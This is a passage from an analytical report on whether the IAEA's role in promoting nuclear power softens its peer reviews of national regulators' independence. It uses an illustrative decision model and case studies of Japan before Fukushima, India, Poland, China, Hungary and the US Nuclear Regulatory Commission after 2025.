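
In this model the expert can claim anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with models in which experts can withhold evidence but not lie about it. IRRS reports are closer to the latter, because a reviewer can leave out a worrying interview but can't easily invent a statute that anyone can look up. An audience that knows what evidence the reviewer holds can treat an omission as bad news. Outsiders seldom know what an IRRS team saw, so when a report doesn't mention a problem, they can't tell whether the team found none or left it out.

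### When a promoter would criticise

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates for the IAEA. A reviewer believes with probability *p* that a regulator is captured and must publish either a clean report or a critical one. Three costs matter to the reviewer:

- *H* is the cost of false reassurance, which arises when a captured regulator gets a clean report.
- *C* is the cost of a false alarm, which arises when a sound regulator gets a critical report.
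- *P* is the damage to the promotional goal from any critical report, whether or not the criticism is right.

A clean report has an expected cost of *pH*. A critical report has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C* + *P*. The reviewer criticises when the clean report would cost more, which gives this rule:

*p* > (*C* + *P*) / (*H* + *C*)

An accident might also hurt the promoter. If *A* is the promoter's expected loss from leaving a captured regulator alone, *A* adds to *H*, and the denominator becomes *H* + *A* + *C*. The table shows the thresholds with *H* = 10 and *C* = 2.

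| What the reviewer takes into account | Calculation | Criticises when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No promotional goal | 2 / 12 | 0.17 |
| Promotional cost of 4 | 6 / 12 | 0.50 |
| Promotional cost of 4, accident loss of 10 | 6 / 22 | 0.27 |
| The same, with the accident loss discounted to a tenth | 6 / 13 | 0.46 |

A reviewer with no promotional goal criticises a regulator once the chance that the regulator is captured passes one in six. The promoter in the second row criticises only once that chance passes one in two. If the chance were 30 per cent, the reviewer with no promotional goal would write a critical report and the promoter would not.

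The fear of an accident removes much of this difference, but only if officials take the loss seriously. An accident may happen long after they have left office, or never, whereas an offended government will complain at once. Even if officials count the loss in full, it would have to be 24 rather than 10 to bring the threshold back to 0.17, because the promoter incurs *P* for every critical report but suffers *A* only when the regulator is captured.

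Leniency can have other causes. The fear of losing future invitations discourages critical reports in the same way as *P*. A reviewer may also care less about false reassurance than the public does, because the public bears most of the harm. If the reviewer counts only half of *H*, the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.29 without any promotional goal.

### What readers should infer from a report

Readers see the report but not the reviewer's private estimate. Suppose 30 per cent of regulators are captured. A strict reviewer criticises 80 per cent of the captured regulators and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the sound ones. A lenient reviewer criticises 30 per cent of the captured regulators and 2 per cent of the sound ones. The table applies these figures, which are also invented, to 1,000 regulators.

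| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Captured regulators that get a critical report | 240 of 300 | 90 of 300 |
| Sound regulators that get a critical report | 70 of 700 | 14 of 700 |
| Chance of capture after a clean report | 60 of 690 (8.7%) | 210 of 896 (23.4%) |
| Chance of capture after a critical report | 240 of 310 (77%) | 90 of 104 (87%) |

A clean report from the lenient reviewer lowers the chance that a regulator is captured only from 30 to 23.4 per cent, so praise from a promoter is weak evidence, while its criticism is strong evidence because it is reluctant to publish it. A reader who mistook the lenient reviewer for a strict one would put the chance of capture after a clean report at 8.7 per cent. Knowing that the reviewer is lenient prevents this mistake but doesn't help the reader identify which 210 of the 896 regulators with clean reports are captured.

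Criticism from the lenient reviewer is stronger evidence here because its higher bar removes a larger share of false alarms than of correct ones. Leniency would not have this effect if it came from managers blocking reports. If managers blocked half of strict reviewers' critical reports at random, a critical report would still imply a 77 per cent chance of capture, while the chance after a clean report would rise to 21 per cent. If managers mainly blocked the best-founded criticism, because it threatened nuclear programmes most, the remaining critical reports would be weaker evidence than if none had been blocked.

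On the question of capture, an IRRS report counts as clean if it makes no recommendations about independence, even if it makes twenty about staffing and paperwork. The example therefore applies to individual findings on independence, and a reader would need to know how often reviewers make such findings about sound regulators and about captured ones.

### Who decides

The calculation assumes that the reviewer who bears the promotional loss also decides what the report says. In an IRRS mission, visiting regulators make the findings, while IAEA staff help to choose those regulators and approve the report. If the visitors do not care about the agency's promotional goal, their threshold stays at 0.17. If they take on a quarter of its concern, perhaps out of politeness towards their hosts, *P* falls from 4 to 1 and the threshold is 0.25.

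The agency's choice of experts could also raise the threshold. Diplomatic experts might weigh a false alarm twice as heavily as others do, which would make *C* equal to 4 and their threshold 0.29, even with no promotional cost. Every finding in the report would still be the experts' honest opinion, so a researcher would have to compare the teams the IAEA chose with those it could have chosen to detect this influence.

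The example also assumes that the two reviewers see the same evidence, which is doubtful. The multitask model suggests that a promoter might look less hard. But a host government might speak more freely to an agency it regards as a friend, or refuse to admit a stricter reviewer. If it refused, the alternative to a lenient review would be no review, and a reader would be left with the original 30 per cent.

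Finally, the reviewer in the example writes one report, whereas the IAEA expects to publish many. A government invites reviewers partly because it wants a favourable verdict that its public will believe. Each time a regulator the agency has praised is found to be captured, the agency's praise becomes less valuable to the next host. A promoter that looked far enough ahead might therefore gain from a critical report. *P* would then be negative, and the promoter's threshold would be lower than that of a reviewer with no promotional goal.

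## The 2007 review of Japan's nuclear regulator

The strongest evidence for critics of the IAEA comes from Japan. An IRRS team reviewed the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in June 2007, and investigators examined it in far more depth after the Fukushima accident. A comparison of the two accounts shows that the team badly misjudged NISA's independence, but it is harder to establish why.

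### NISA's place in the ministry

The government created NISA after an earlier regulator had failed. In September 1999 an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction at a small fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers and exposed hundreds of others to radiation. According to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, the Science and Technology Agency had not properly assessed the plant's hazards when licensing it, and its inspectors later missed breaches of the licence. In January 2001 the government moved much of that agency's regulatory work to a new Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), as part of a wider reorganisation meant mainly to save money.

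METI was responsible for Japan's energy supply, including nuclear power. METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (ANRE) managed nuclear energy policy, and the government placed NISA inside ANRE. This was still a small step towards separation, because NISA gave safety its own agency. METI's predecessor had licensed commercial reactors since 1978 while also developing nuclear power.

NISA reviewed licence applications, but the minister of METI signed the licences. Before signing, the minister had to consider the opinions of two commissions attached to the Cabinet Office. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) checked NISA's safety review, and the Atomic Energy Commission commented on energy policy and finance. A separate body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), carried out some inspections for NISA.

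NISA had about 350 people working on nuclear safety in 2007, and they followed one of two career paths. "Policy makers" joined METI from university and moved between its departments, usually staying at NISA for at least three years, so some could expect to return to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. "Experts" joined in mid-career, mostly from private companies such as reactor manufacturers and operators, and then stayed.

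### How the team spent its time

Five people, two of them IAEA staff, visited Tokyo from 5 to 8 February 2007 to prepare the mission. Japanese officials listed the regulator's effective independence as a key topic and proposed it for a policy discussion. The visitors asked NISA to prepare specific examples of how it dealt with METI and ANRE.

The IAEA also wrote that the reviewers would need "sufficient contact with reality" in June. For this they were to meet outside organisations, and those suggested included METI, ANRE, plant operators, local governments and non-governmental organisations. NISA and the team then agreed on a list, and in June the reviewers met ANRE, the NSC, JNES, the power companies' federation, an institute founded by the nuclear industry and a member of a ministry advisory committee. They also visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant and the NISA inspectors based there.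 The programme included no meetings with local governments, non-governmental organisations or any part of METI other than NISA and ANRE.

The team spent little of its six days on NISA's place in the ministry. On Monday afternoon, half of the reviewers discussed relations between NISA, METI, ANRE and the other bodies in a session scheduled for two and a half hours. Reviewers interviewed ANRE on Thursday morning, in the same two-hour period as the NSC and JNES. Ian Grant of the Canadian regulator and Charles-Antoine Louet of the French one were responsible for the chapter on independence. NISA received the draft report at 12.30 on Friday, had the afternoon to consider it, and discussed it with the team that evening and on Saturday.

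### What the team found

The team concluded that NISA was "effectively independent from ANRE", as the IAEA required. It cited the minister's legal obligation to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion, and METI's strategic plan, which was based on that priority. The team suggested only that legislation could reflect this independence "more clearly in future". The chapter contains none of the examples that the preparatory team had requested.

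The IAEA listed 17 good practices, 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions. Independence is not among the three major findings in the executive summary, nor among the matters the reviewers gave high priority. The summary does not mention that NISA was inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power.

The team was much more critical of NISA's inspection powers. By law, inspectors could interview people and request documents only at set times, and some access at other times depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. NISA could not easily change the type or frequency of inspections, because the law fixed them. The team recommended that NISA be able to inspect at any time and that it clarify its authority to shut down a plant for poor performance, since the law was clear only about faulty equipment. Even so, the team concluded that Japan had a "systematic and robust" approach to inspection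 and enforcement.

The team thought NISA was too overbearing with industry rather than too close to it. It had the impression that NISA tended to "direct and overrule" operators instead of listening to them. It suggested that NISA continue to develop frank and open but formal relations with the companies it regulated, and build trust with them. It also counted NISA's "relationship management" programme as a good practice. Under the programme, NISA's head met the presidents of the power companies, and inspectors carried a pocket handbook with ten rules for promoting mutual trust. The advice was consistent with the IAEA's own standard, which calls for "mutual understanding and respect" between regulator and operator. The team's impression does not rule out capture by industry, because a regulator can be domineering over paperwork and still give way on expensive safety upgrades.

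The reviewers knew that power companies had hidden safety problems. In 2002, employees' reports had exposed false records at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, and more cases had since emerged across the industry. The team praised METI for ordering an investigation of the whole energy industry, calling it "a most positive example" of successful fact finding, and did not treat the discoveries as a reason to doubt the regulator.

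The team made only a suggestion about severe accidents, the IAEA's term for accidents worse than a plant's design allowed for. It suggested that NISA continue to develop a systematic approach to them. The IAEA recorded that Japan had no legal regulations for severe accidents because officials considered the plants safe enough already, and that companies took precautions voluntarily. Less than three weeks after the reviewers visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, an earthquake struck the plant. The final report came out five months after the earthquake, and its advice on severe accidents was still only a suggestion.

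### What investigators found after the accident

In July 2012 an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described the regulators as captured by the companies they oversaw, which had resisted stricter rules through the power companies' federation. The IRRS team had interviewed representatives of the federation in 2007. The commission also partly blamed NISA's position inside METI.

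Three years later, the IAEA published its own report on the accident, with contributions from about 180 experts from 42 countries. One of its five technical volumes, *Safety Assessment* (2015), examines the regulator and states that NISA "lacked the requisite de jure independence" (independence in law) from those responsible for promoting nuclear energy. It notes that NISA was subordinate to a minister responsible for both nuclear energy policy and penalising the companies, and that budget pressure and job rotation limited the competence of NISA's staff.

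The table compares the team's advice with the IAEA's later account of the same subjects.

| Subject | Finding in 2007 | Grade | The IAEA's account in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The law could reflect NISA's independence from ANRE more clearly | Suggestion | NISA lacked the required legal independence |
| Severe accidents | NISA should continue to develop a systematic approach | Suggestion | Nobody took effective action |
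| Ten-yearly safety reviews by operators | Operators should report all conclusions to NISA | Suggestion | A stricter process would have provided a formal way to re-examine tsunami risks |
| Job rotation | NISA should consider different patterns, especially for senior managers | Suggestion | Rotation hampered NISA in keeping specialist expertise |
| Inspectors' access | Inspectors should be able to inspect at any time | Recommendation | The law still restricted access when the accident happened |
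| Roles of NISA and the NSC | Someone should clarify them | Recommendation | Complex arrangements appear to have hampered regulation |

The team therefore identified several weaknesses that contributed to the accident, and the 2015 contributors credit it for this. But the team gave the lower grade to most of the weaknesses that mattered most in 2011. NISA asked companies to reassess earthquake and tsunami risks when the nuclear safety guidelines changed in 2006, but it had no legal basis to order improvements to existing plants. TEPCO had not finished its reassessment when the tsunami struck.

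The 2015 volume is inconsistent about what the 2007 mission established. Its summary of the chapter on regulation relies on the mission, and on peer reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, for the view that Japan had "the organizations and systems necessary to meet IAEA safety standards", and attributes the weaknesses to how those systems worked in practice. The same summary says that NISA lacked the "requisite" legal independence, which is a fault in the system itself. Both statements can be true only if the standards did not require legal independence, and then it is unclear why the summary uses the word "requisite". With so many contributors, careless drafting could have caused this. For critics, it matters more that after the accident had exposed the Japanese system's failings, the IAEA continued to cite the mission as evidence that the system was basically sound.

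The 2015 contributors also warn about hindsight, since people who know how an event turned out tend to think it was predictable. The warning applies to judgements of the 2007 team, which could not have known that a tsunami would come. But the team knew, and wrote in its report, that NISA belonged to ANRE, that METI promoted nuclear energy, that officials rotated through METI, that operators' measures for severe accidents were voluntary and that companies had falsified records.

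### Possible explanations

Critics attribute the team's leniency to the IAEA's duty to promote nuclear power. There are several other explanations, and more than one may be true.

The scope Japan chose explains little, because it included the legal framework and NISA's relations with ANRE. It had more influence on the balance of praise, since NISA also asked the team to cover its public information work, and two of the 17 good practices concern its dealings with the public.

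The team's reliance on Japan's own account is a better explanation. The 2015 contributors note that the Japanese government claimed NISA and ANRE were effectively separate agencies. The team's finding closely matches that claim. Its two reasons for the finding describe what the minister was supposed to do, and reviewers could have taken both from laws and plans that Japan supplied. Evidence such as a case in which NISA had refused something ANRE wanted would have tested the claim.

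GS-R-1 also made a mild finding easier to reach. The standard was concerned with pressure, so a team that believed NISA was free of it could respond to the gap in the law with a suggestion. That does not explain why the team believed NISA was free of pressure. The standard also covered every body charged with promoting nuclear technologies, and the team wrote that both METI and ANRE promoted nuclear energy. Yet it compared NISA only with ANRE and gave no explicit verdict on whether NISA was independent of METI, whose minister signed the licences.

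Even if the reviewers had had more than six days and had interviewed more people, including some with no reason to protect NISA, they would still have found it hard to detect capture that worked through shared beliefs. According to the 2015 volume, the organisations involved in Japanese nuclear power reinforced each other's basic assumptions about safety. In 1992, for example, the NSC declared severe accidents so unlikely that "they could not occur from an engineering viewpoint", based on risk studies that left out earthquakes and tsunamis. Regulators who sincerely believe that the plants are safe do not need to be pressured into leniency, so they will truthfully tell a reviewer who asks that they are under no pressure.

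Courtesy between regulators probably influenced how the team addressed its advice. NISA hosted the review and gave the reviewers a dinner on the first evening. Nine of the ten recommendations are addressed to NISA, and the tenth names no one. None is addressed to the government, even where only a change in the law would help. For instance, the team recommended that NISA "ensure" its inspectors could inspect at any time, although the law prevented this. A finding that NISA lacked independence would have been a criticism of METI, which was not the team's main counterpart.

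The IAEA was also still establishing its review service. The first full-scope mission had gone to France in 2006, and Lacoste, who led the Tokyo team, was head of the French regulator. In the foreword, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei quoted a resolution in which members noted "with satisfaction" the growing interest in the service. Any such service has a reason to be tactful because it needs future invitations, and that need was therefore especially strong in 2007.

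Japan's response to the mission explains why nobody corrected what the reviewers wrote, but not why they wrote it. The 2015 contributors list only one IRRS mission to Japan before the accident, and the next came in 2016, after the government had abolished NISA. A follow-up at the interval the IAEA now advises would have come between 2009 and 2011 and shown that the suggestion on severe accidents remained open. However, it might only have checked whether the law on independence had become clearer, because the 2007 team had decided that NISA was effectively independent.

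The argument that the IAEA's promotional mandate influenced the review rests on where the team was lenient. It was mild about independence, and a public statement that Japan's regulator was not independent would have damaged confidence in nuclear power more than a dispute about inspection times. On the other hand, a promoter of nuclear power would have little reason to recommend unrestricted inspections and a clearer power to close plants, both of which could cost operators money. Reliance on the host's account and deference to its ministry would produce the same pattern of leniency. The published report contains direct evidence of both, but none that the IAEA's interest in nuclear power affected the wording.

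### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations differ mainly in when the mild wording appeared and who proposed it.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The IAEA's promotional mandate | IAEA staff weakened the finding, or chose lenient reviewers, in order to protect nuclear power |
| Protecting the new review service | Staff worried about future invitations when they discussed the wording |
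| Reliance on Japan's account | The reviewers' first notes already repeated the claims in Japan's self-assessment |
| Courtesy to the host | The reviewers wrote something stronger and withdrew it after talking to NISA |
| The wording of the standard | The reviewers were uneasy about METI's role but thought that GS-R-1 allowed it |

Some of the necessary documents certainly existed, since the IAEA records that the team gave NISA a draft on 29 June and handed over "draft technical notes" at the exit meeting on 30 June. Comparing these with the report of 20 December would show whether the finding on independence changed during the discussions in Tokyo or in the months afterwards, when IAEA staff could influence the text without the team present. NISA's comments on the draft would show whether it objected to anything about independence. If the wording did not change between the first draft and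 the final report, that would count against interference by IAEA managers, though not against the selection of lenient reviewers.

Interviews or memoirs could fill gaps the drafts leave. Grant and Louet would be the most useful witnesses on why the chapter discusses ANRE and not METI, and the IAEA coordinator, Gustavo Caruso, on how the agency chose the team. Their memories would be weaker evidence than the drafts, because all three would be explaining a judgement that later events discredited. Reviews of other countries could also help test whether the mandate caused bias, because such a bias should also appear where the host was less powerful than Japan or the regulator's position was different.

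### The later missions to Japan

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012, and an IRRS team reviewed the new regulator over two weeks in January 2016. The team of 19 experts from 17 countries, with five IAEA staff, covered much more than power plants but left out most of the work then under way at the damaged Fukushima site (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan*, 2016). Its leader, Philippe Jamet of France, had given the closing remarks in 2007 as an IAEA director, and Caruso again served as coordinator.

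The 2016 reviewers explained their verdict on independence in more detail than the 2007 reviewers had. The NRA was attached to the environment ministry, clearly separate from METI. The prime minister appointed its chairman and commissioners with the consent of the Diet, and bodies that promoted nuclear energy had no part in approving its budget. Under a "no-return rule", NRA staff could not transfer to government organisations that promoted nuclear energy. The 2007 reviewers had treated the movement of officials between NISA and METI as a "temporary loss" of expertise, but Japanese lawmakers now treated such moves as a threat to independence.

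The team concluded that the NRA's openness and some of its decisions suggested a high level of integrity, and that in these respects it had shown "effective (de facto) independence". The team also counted the creation of an independent regulator as a good practice. This verdict is better supported than the one in 2007, because the reviewers had evidence of both legal separation and independent conduct. The NRA had recently told the education and science ministry to find another operator for Monju, an experimental reactor with a record of safety violations. But the no-return rule had a five-year transitional period, so it was not yet fully in force when the reviewers cited it. The NRA was also little more than three years old, and the accident was still recent enough that few politicians would have wanted to be seen interfering.

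The reviewers also advised Japan to amend its legislation so that the NRA could inspect more effectively. Nine years earlier, the first team had recommended that inspectors be free to visit plants at any time. A follow-up team visited in January 2020. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the team reported that the NRA could now make unannounced inspections at any time, and asked for further work on the NRA's management system and the radiation protection of workers. The magazine's summary includes no finding on independence, a subject on which the 2016 team had already been satisfied.

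## What IAEA reviews in other countries say about independence

If the IAEA's promotional mandate softened its review of Japan, it should have softened its reviews of other countries too. IRRS teams have made more than 150 visits, enough to reveal a pattern, but the IAEA has published little about how often the teams find that a regulator lacks independence.

### How many reviews there are, and how many are public

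The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) started in Romania in 2006. According to *IRRS Worldwide*, teams had carried out more than eighty missions by 2016, including follow-ups. The IAEA (2018) announced the hundredth mission two years later, when a team was in Hungary. The total was 149 at the end of 2024. Teams visited at least China, Hungary and Thailand in 2025 and Belgium and Lithuania in 2026, bringing it to at least 154.

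The pace has stayed at about eight visits a year. That is less than half of the 18 full visits a year, plus follow-ups, that would be needed if all 180 members followed the agency's advice on a ten-year cycle.

The number of public reports is harder to establish. The IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* lists missions, with a link wherever the public can download a report. It has links for IRRS missions to the Netherlands, Türkiye and Bangladesh, for follow-ups in Lithuania, Romania and Greece, and for a review of the IAEA's own internal regulator, but none for security missions to Kuwait, Belarus and Senegal. These entries are too few to estimate the share of reports that are public, but they are consistent with the IAEA's 90-day rule for IRRS reports. Some hosts publish sooner. Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, released its report less than two months after the team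 left, according to *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026).

The reports that hosts withhold are likely to be the critical ones, so even if only one in ten were secret, those could include a large share of the harshest findings on independence.

### What the IAEA says about its own findings

The IAEA's clearest recent statement is in its annual survey of trends. *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) says that the IRRS and the agency's other review services "continue to identify the need to strengthen regulatory body independence". Independence comes first in its list of recurring subjects, ahead of staff numbers, competence and licensing procedures.

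The IAEA therefore acknowledges that its reviewers repeatedly criticise regulators' independence. It doesn't say how many reports contain such a finding, how many of the findings are recommendations, or which countries received them. It does publish figures on related subjects. In the same survey, it reports that 88 of 112 member states with a published profile in its radiation safety database have arrangements that are at least satisfactory, and that 12 states improved their profiles in a year.

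The survey's summary of the past year's IRRS missions does not fit easily with the statement, because the agency does not list independence among the difficulties regulators had. It says regulators had difficulty working with other authorities, planning for future staff, documenting their own procedures, and making rules on radiation exposure at work and in medicine. Teams carried out only four full missions and three follow-ups in 2024, so the subject may not have come up much that year. The statement also covers services other than the IRRS and may reflect older reports.

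A count of findings about independence would be of limited use unless it separated countries with nuclear plants from those without. The IRRS is open to any state that uses radiation, including those whose regulators deal only with hospitals, factories and laboratories. Telling such a country that its regulator depends too much on the health ministry does no harm to nuclear power. Fifty findings of that kind would be compatible with a strong bias in favour of reactors, but ten recommendations to governments building reactors would be good evidence against it.

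The IAEA was more candid about the general problem after Fukushima. It wrote in *Strengthening Nuclear Regulatory Effectiveness in the Light of the Accident* (2013) that some countries had sped up the separation of their regulators, but that the separation of promotion from supervision "has not been completed worldwide". It did not name the countries where the separation was incomplete.

The same IAEA report gave the results of a special module that teams had used in every IRRS mission since the accident to examine how regulators had responded to it. The agency's analysis suggested "no major implications for the regulatory regimes of the reviewed countries". Those countries were South Korea, Germany, Slovenia, Switzerland, Canada, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates, Slovakia, Finland, Bulgaria and Poland. Eight of the eleven are in Europe, and all had asked for a visit. The result may be accurate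 for them, but it is weak evidence about countries where separation was incomplete.

### What reviewers told individual governments

India received one of the most direct findings. Its regulator, the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, was set up by a government order in 1983 rather than by a law of its own. It reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also headed the department that controls the country's nuclear power company. The IRRS team that visited in March 2015 recommended that the government put the board's independence into law and separate it from bodies whose interests could unduly influence its decisions. Japan had a similar arrangement in 2007, with NISA inside METI, but the team that visited that year made only a suggestion and did not address it to the government.

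This counts against the idea that the IAEA's mandate prevents such findings, because India was planning many more reactors. The evidence is weaker because India's national auditor had already publicly criticised the board's legal position in 2012, and it was easier for the IAEA to repeat that complaint than to raise it first. The recommendation also had no quick effect. India passed a new nuclear law, the SHANTI Act, only in December 2025. The Act gives the board a basis in statute and opens nuclear power to private companies, whose investors may have influenced the timing more than a ten-year-old report did. Statutory status meets the first half of the recommendation, but whether the second half is met depends on who appoints the board's members and whom they answer to in practice.

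Poland is a useful test because it is preparing to build its first nuclear power plants, and a promoter of nuclear power would want a newcomer to succeed. According to a summary in NucNet's *News tagged with 'IRRS'*, an IAEA mission judged Poland's regulator, PAA, to be "prepared for launch" of a major nuclear programme and called its independence the main challenge. The reviewers reported this criticism, but they combined it with an endorsement that the government could use, and calling independence a future challenge does not require anyone to delay a reactor. If independence was its main weakness, one could question whether the regulator was ready. The reviewers may have thought that a gap in the law mattered less while there was no plant to license.

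The IAEA has also had its own internal regulator reviewed, an official on its staff who oversees the use of radioactive material in its laboratories. In autumn 2024, at Director General Grossi's request, ten regulators from ten countries and two IAEA staff members spent ten days on the review. World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* reports that the team suggested the agency consider formalising its arrangements to ensure that the regulator stays independent. The team also advised it to review whether the regulator has enough people and money. The reviewers were thus willing to tell the organisation that had recruited them that its regulator's independence rested partly on informal arrangements, though the laboratories are small and the advice threatened no nuclear programme.

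Findings about a regulator's funding can also bear on its independence, since a regulator that must ask a hostile ministry for its budget each year is easier to pressure. In Belgium in 2023, reviewers noted the need to secure enough funds and skills for the regulator (World Nuclear News, *Belgium committed to nuclear safety, says IAEA*, 2023). In March 2026, a follow-up team judged that the government and the regulator had addressed the earlier findings (Dalton, *IAEA Praises Belgium's Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety*, 2026).

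Several other hosts received praise for their regulators' independence:

- In Hungary, reviewers identified as a good performance the special legal status of the regulator, OAH, which reports directly to parliament. They considered that this allowed "a high level of effective independence", according to Nuclear Engineering International.
- In South Korea, the team leader said the country had made "significant strides in establishing an independent regulatory body". Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA assesses Korea's nuclear safety regulations* gives the team as 17 regulators from 14 countries and four IAEA staff.
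- In China, the mission ended with praise for "impressive headway in establishing a capable and independent regulatory body", quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*.

The verdict on China is the most open to question. The regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, belongs to the Ministry of Ecology and Environment, so it is separate from the ministries and companies that build reactors, as NISA was not. But China had 32 reactors in operation when a team last visited in 2016 and 59 at the time of the new review, with another 32 under construction, a record that suggests the government favors nuclear power. Putting the regulator in a different ministry does not protect it from pressure from the top of the government. A team could judge how strong that pressure is only by examining decisions in which the regulator had delayed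 or refused something the leadership wanted.

Hungary's arrangement raises a similar but less serious question. Reporting to parliament gives a regulator some protection from ministers, but less if one party controls both parliament and the government. As in Japan in 2007, the reason given for the praise is the regulator's legal position, which establishes only what ought to happen.

The table sets the findings side by side, together with a 2010 review of the United States.

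| Review | What reviewers concluded about independence | Weight they gave it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2010 | Nothing serious enough for a recommendation | Both recommendations concerned the management system |
| India, 2015 | The government should put the regulator's independence into law and separate it from interested bodies | Recommendation |
| Belgium, 2023 | The regulator needs secure funds and skills | Noted as a need |
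| IAEA's internal regulator, 2024 | The agency should consider formalising arrangements for independence | Worded as a suggestion |
| Poland, before its first plants | Independence is the regulator's main challenge | Main challenge |
| Hungary, 2025 | Reporting to parliament allows a high level of independence | Good performance |
| China, 2025 | Impressive headway towards an independent regulator | Praise |
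| South Korea | Significant strides towards an independent regulator | Praise |

The IAEA's reviews of India and Poland show that it sometimes criticises a regulator's independence even where the government wants reactors. These criticisms deserve more weight than its praise, because the agency has a reason to avoid making them. Much of the praise also comes from end-of-visit announcements, which the agency's press staff write.

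Either a promoter or a strict safety reviewer could have made many of the other criticisms. In China, the team said that the regulator's staffing must keep up with the industry's growth, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*. More inspectors make plants safer, and they also let a country license plants faster. The IAEA itself links safety work to nuclear expansion, explaining in its safety survey that it has been aligning its training for regulators with the priorities of its flagship initiatives, which include Atoms4NetZero. A finding distinguishes the two kinds of reviewer only if it could slow a nuclear programme or embarrass the government behind it. Findings on independence can do both, so the missing count matters.

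### The United States since 2025

The United States is the hardest case for the IAEA because its nuclear regulator long served as a model for others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in 1975 as a body separate from the promotion of nuclear power. It hosted an IRRS mission in 2010, when 20 experts spent two weeks mainly at its headquarters and visited two power stations. *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation* (Gavrilas, 2024), a paper from the NRC's staff to its commissioners, lists two recommendations, 20 suggestions and 25 good practices from the mission. In both recommendations, the team asked the NRC to describe and review its management system better. A smaller team returned in 2014, closed one recommendation and 19 suggestions, and added a new suggestion.

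The NRC's position changed in 2025. According to Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, an order President Trump signed in February requires independent agencies to submit their regulatory decisions to the White House before making them final. Another order in May directed a reform of the NRC. In *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the White House blamed the commission's "overly risk-averse culture" for its failure to license new reactors and set a national goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 to 400 gigawatts by 2050.

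Three former NRC chairs, Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve (2025), argued in *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator* that the February order intruded on the traditional autonomy of independent agencies and that the changes threatened the NRC's record. At a roundtable at Columbia University, a participant raised the possibility that a later president who did not favour nuclear power would inherit a regulator whose independence was already weakened. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* also reports a concern that the agency would lose its credibility as staff left.

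Others are less concerned. Stein argues that the NRC was never wholly independent and that this is not necessarily a problem. A White House spokesman, quoted by the journalist Gardner, said that Trump was committed to reforming the commission "while prioritizing safety and resilience". At the NRC's 2026 annual conference, its new chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the agency against people who questioned its independence, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk reforms, roles at Day 1 of RIC 2026* (2026).

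IRRS teams are meant to examine disputes like this one. Under the IAEA's standard, a team would ask whether a president who has set a target for nuclear capacity can now influence decisions about particular reactors. No team has examined the dispute, and the IAEA does not appear to have commented publicly on the NRC's independence since the order of May 2025.

The commissioners discussed inviting a team. In September 2024, before the change of government, the staff had recommended a mission limited to radioactive materials, covering fuel facilities, waste, transport, and medical and industrial sources, but not operating reactors. The staff thought other countries and the public would learn more from a review of something the 2010 team had not covered. They also thought that taking experts away from licensing work to host a reactor review would be "an unacceptable risk to the reputation of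 the agency" for the next few years. If the commission wanted reactors included, they advised waiting until the early 2030s.

On 18 November 2025, the commission approved the materials mission but told staff to wait three years before requesting it (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The staff had proposed a request in 2027 and a mission in 2029. If the request is made in late 2028 and the interval stays the same, a team would arrive around 2030, some 16 years after the last one. David Wright (2025), then chairman, wrote in his vote that the wait would allow "full implementation" of new processes under the May order and a 2024 law on advanced reactors. He added that now was "not the right time" to include reactors. Commissioner Crowell (2025), who had earlier supported a full review, agreed because of the overhaul under way and because he doubted that the NRC had enough money and staff.

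Critics could say that the wait lets the new arrangements settle before any outsider can object to them. The commissioners' reasons have some merit, since a team that came during an overhaul would be reviewing rules about to change, and the staff had advised against including reactors before the orders existed. But the commission itself added the three-year wait, and the chairman tied it to the orders.

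A mission that leaves out reactors still covers independence, because the core modules, including the two on independence, apply whatever the scope. A host's choice of scope is also limited. When NRC staff considered a review confined to new technologies, the IAEA told them it could not support one because its missions and standards apply to types of facility rather than selected technologies.

The IAEA's silence is weak evidence about its mandate, because it was not invited to review the NRC. A safety agency with no promotional duty could comment publicly without an invitation, but it would also hesitate to criticise the government that pays the largest share of its budget. American regulators continue to review those of other countries. Laura Dudes, a senior NRC official, led the team in South Korea, and the United States also supplied a reviewer for the mission to China.

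The Convention on Nuclear Safety offers a second route, because its parties must report to each other on their regulators whether or not they host an IRRS mission. After Fukushima they agreed that national reports should cover measures to protect a regulator's effective independence, with information on IRRS missions where appropriate. The United States took part in the review meeting in Vienna in April 2026. The convention's *Summary Report* (2026) mentions regulatory independence only once among the major common issues, in a remark that it needs stable funding. Groups of countries identified 164 challenges and 57 suggestions at the meeting, but the summary gives only the totals, so a reader can't tell whether anyone raised the NRC. The NRC finished *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) in August 2025 and published it the following May, after the meeting.

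### Who invites a review, and when

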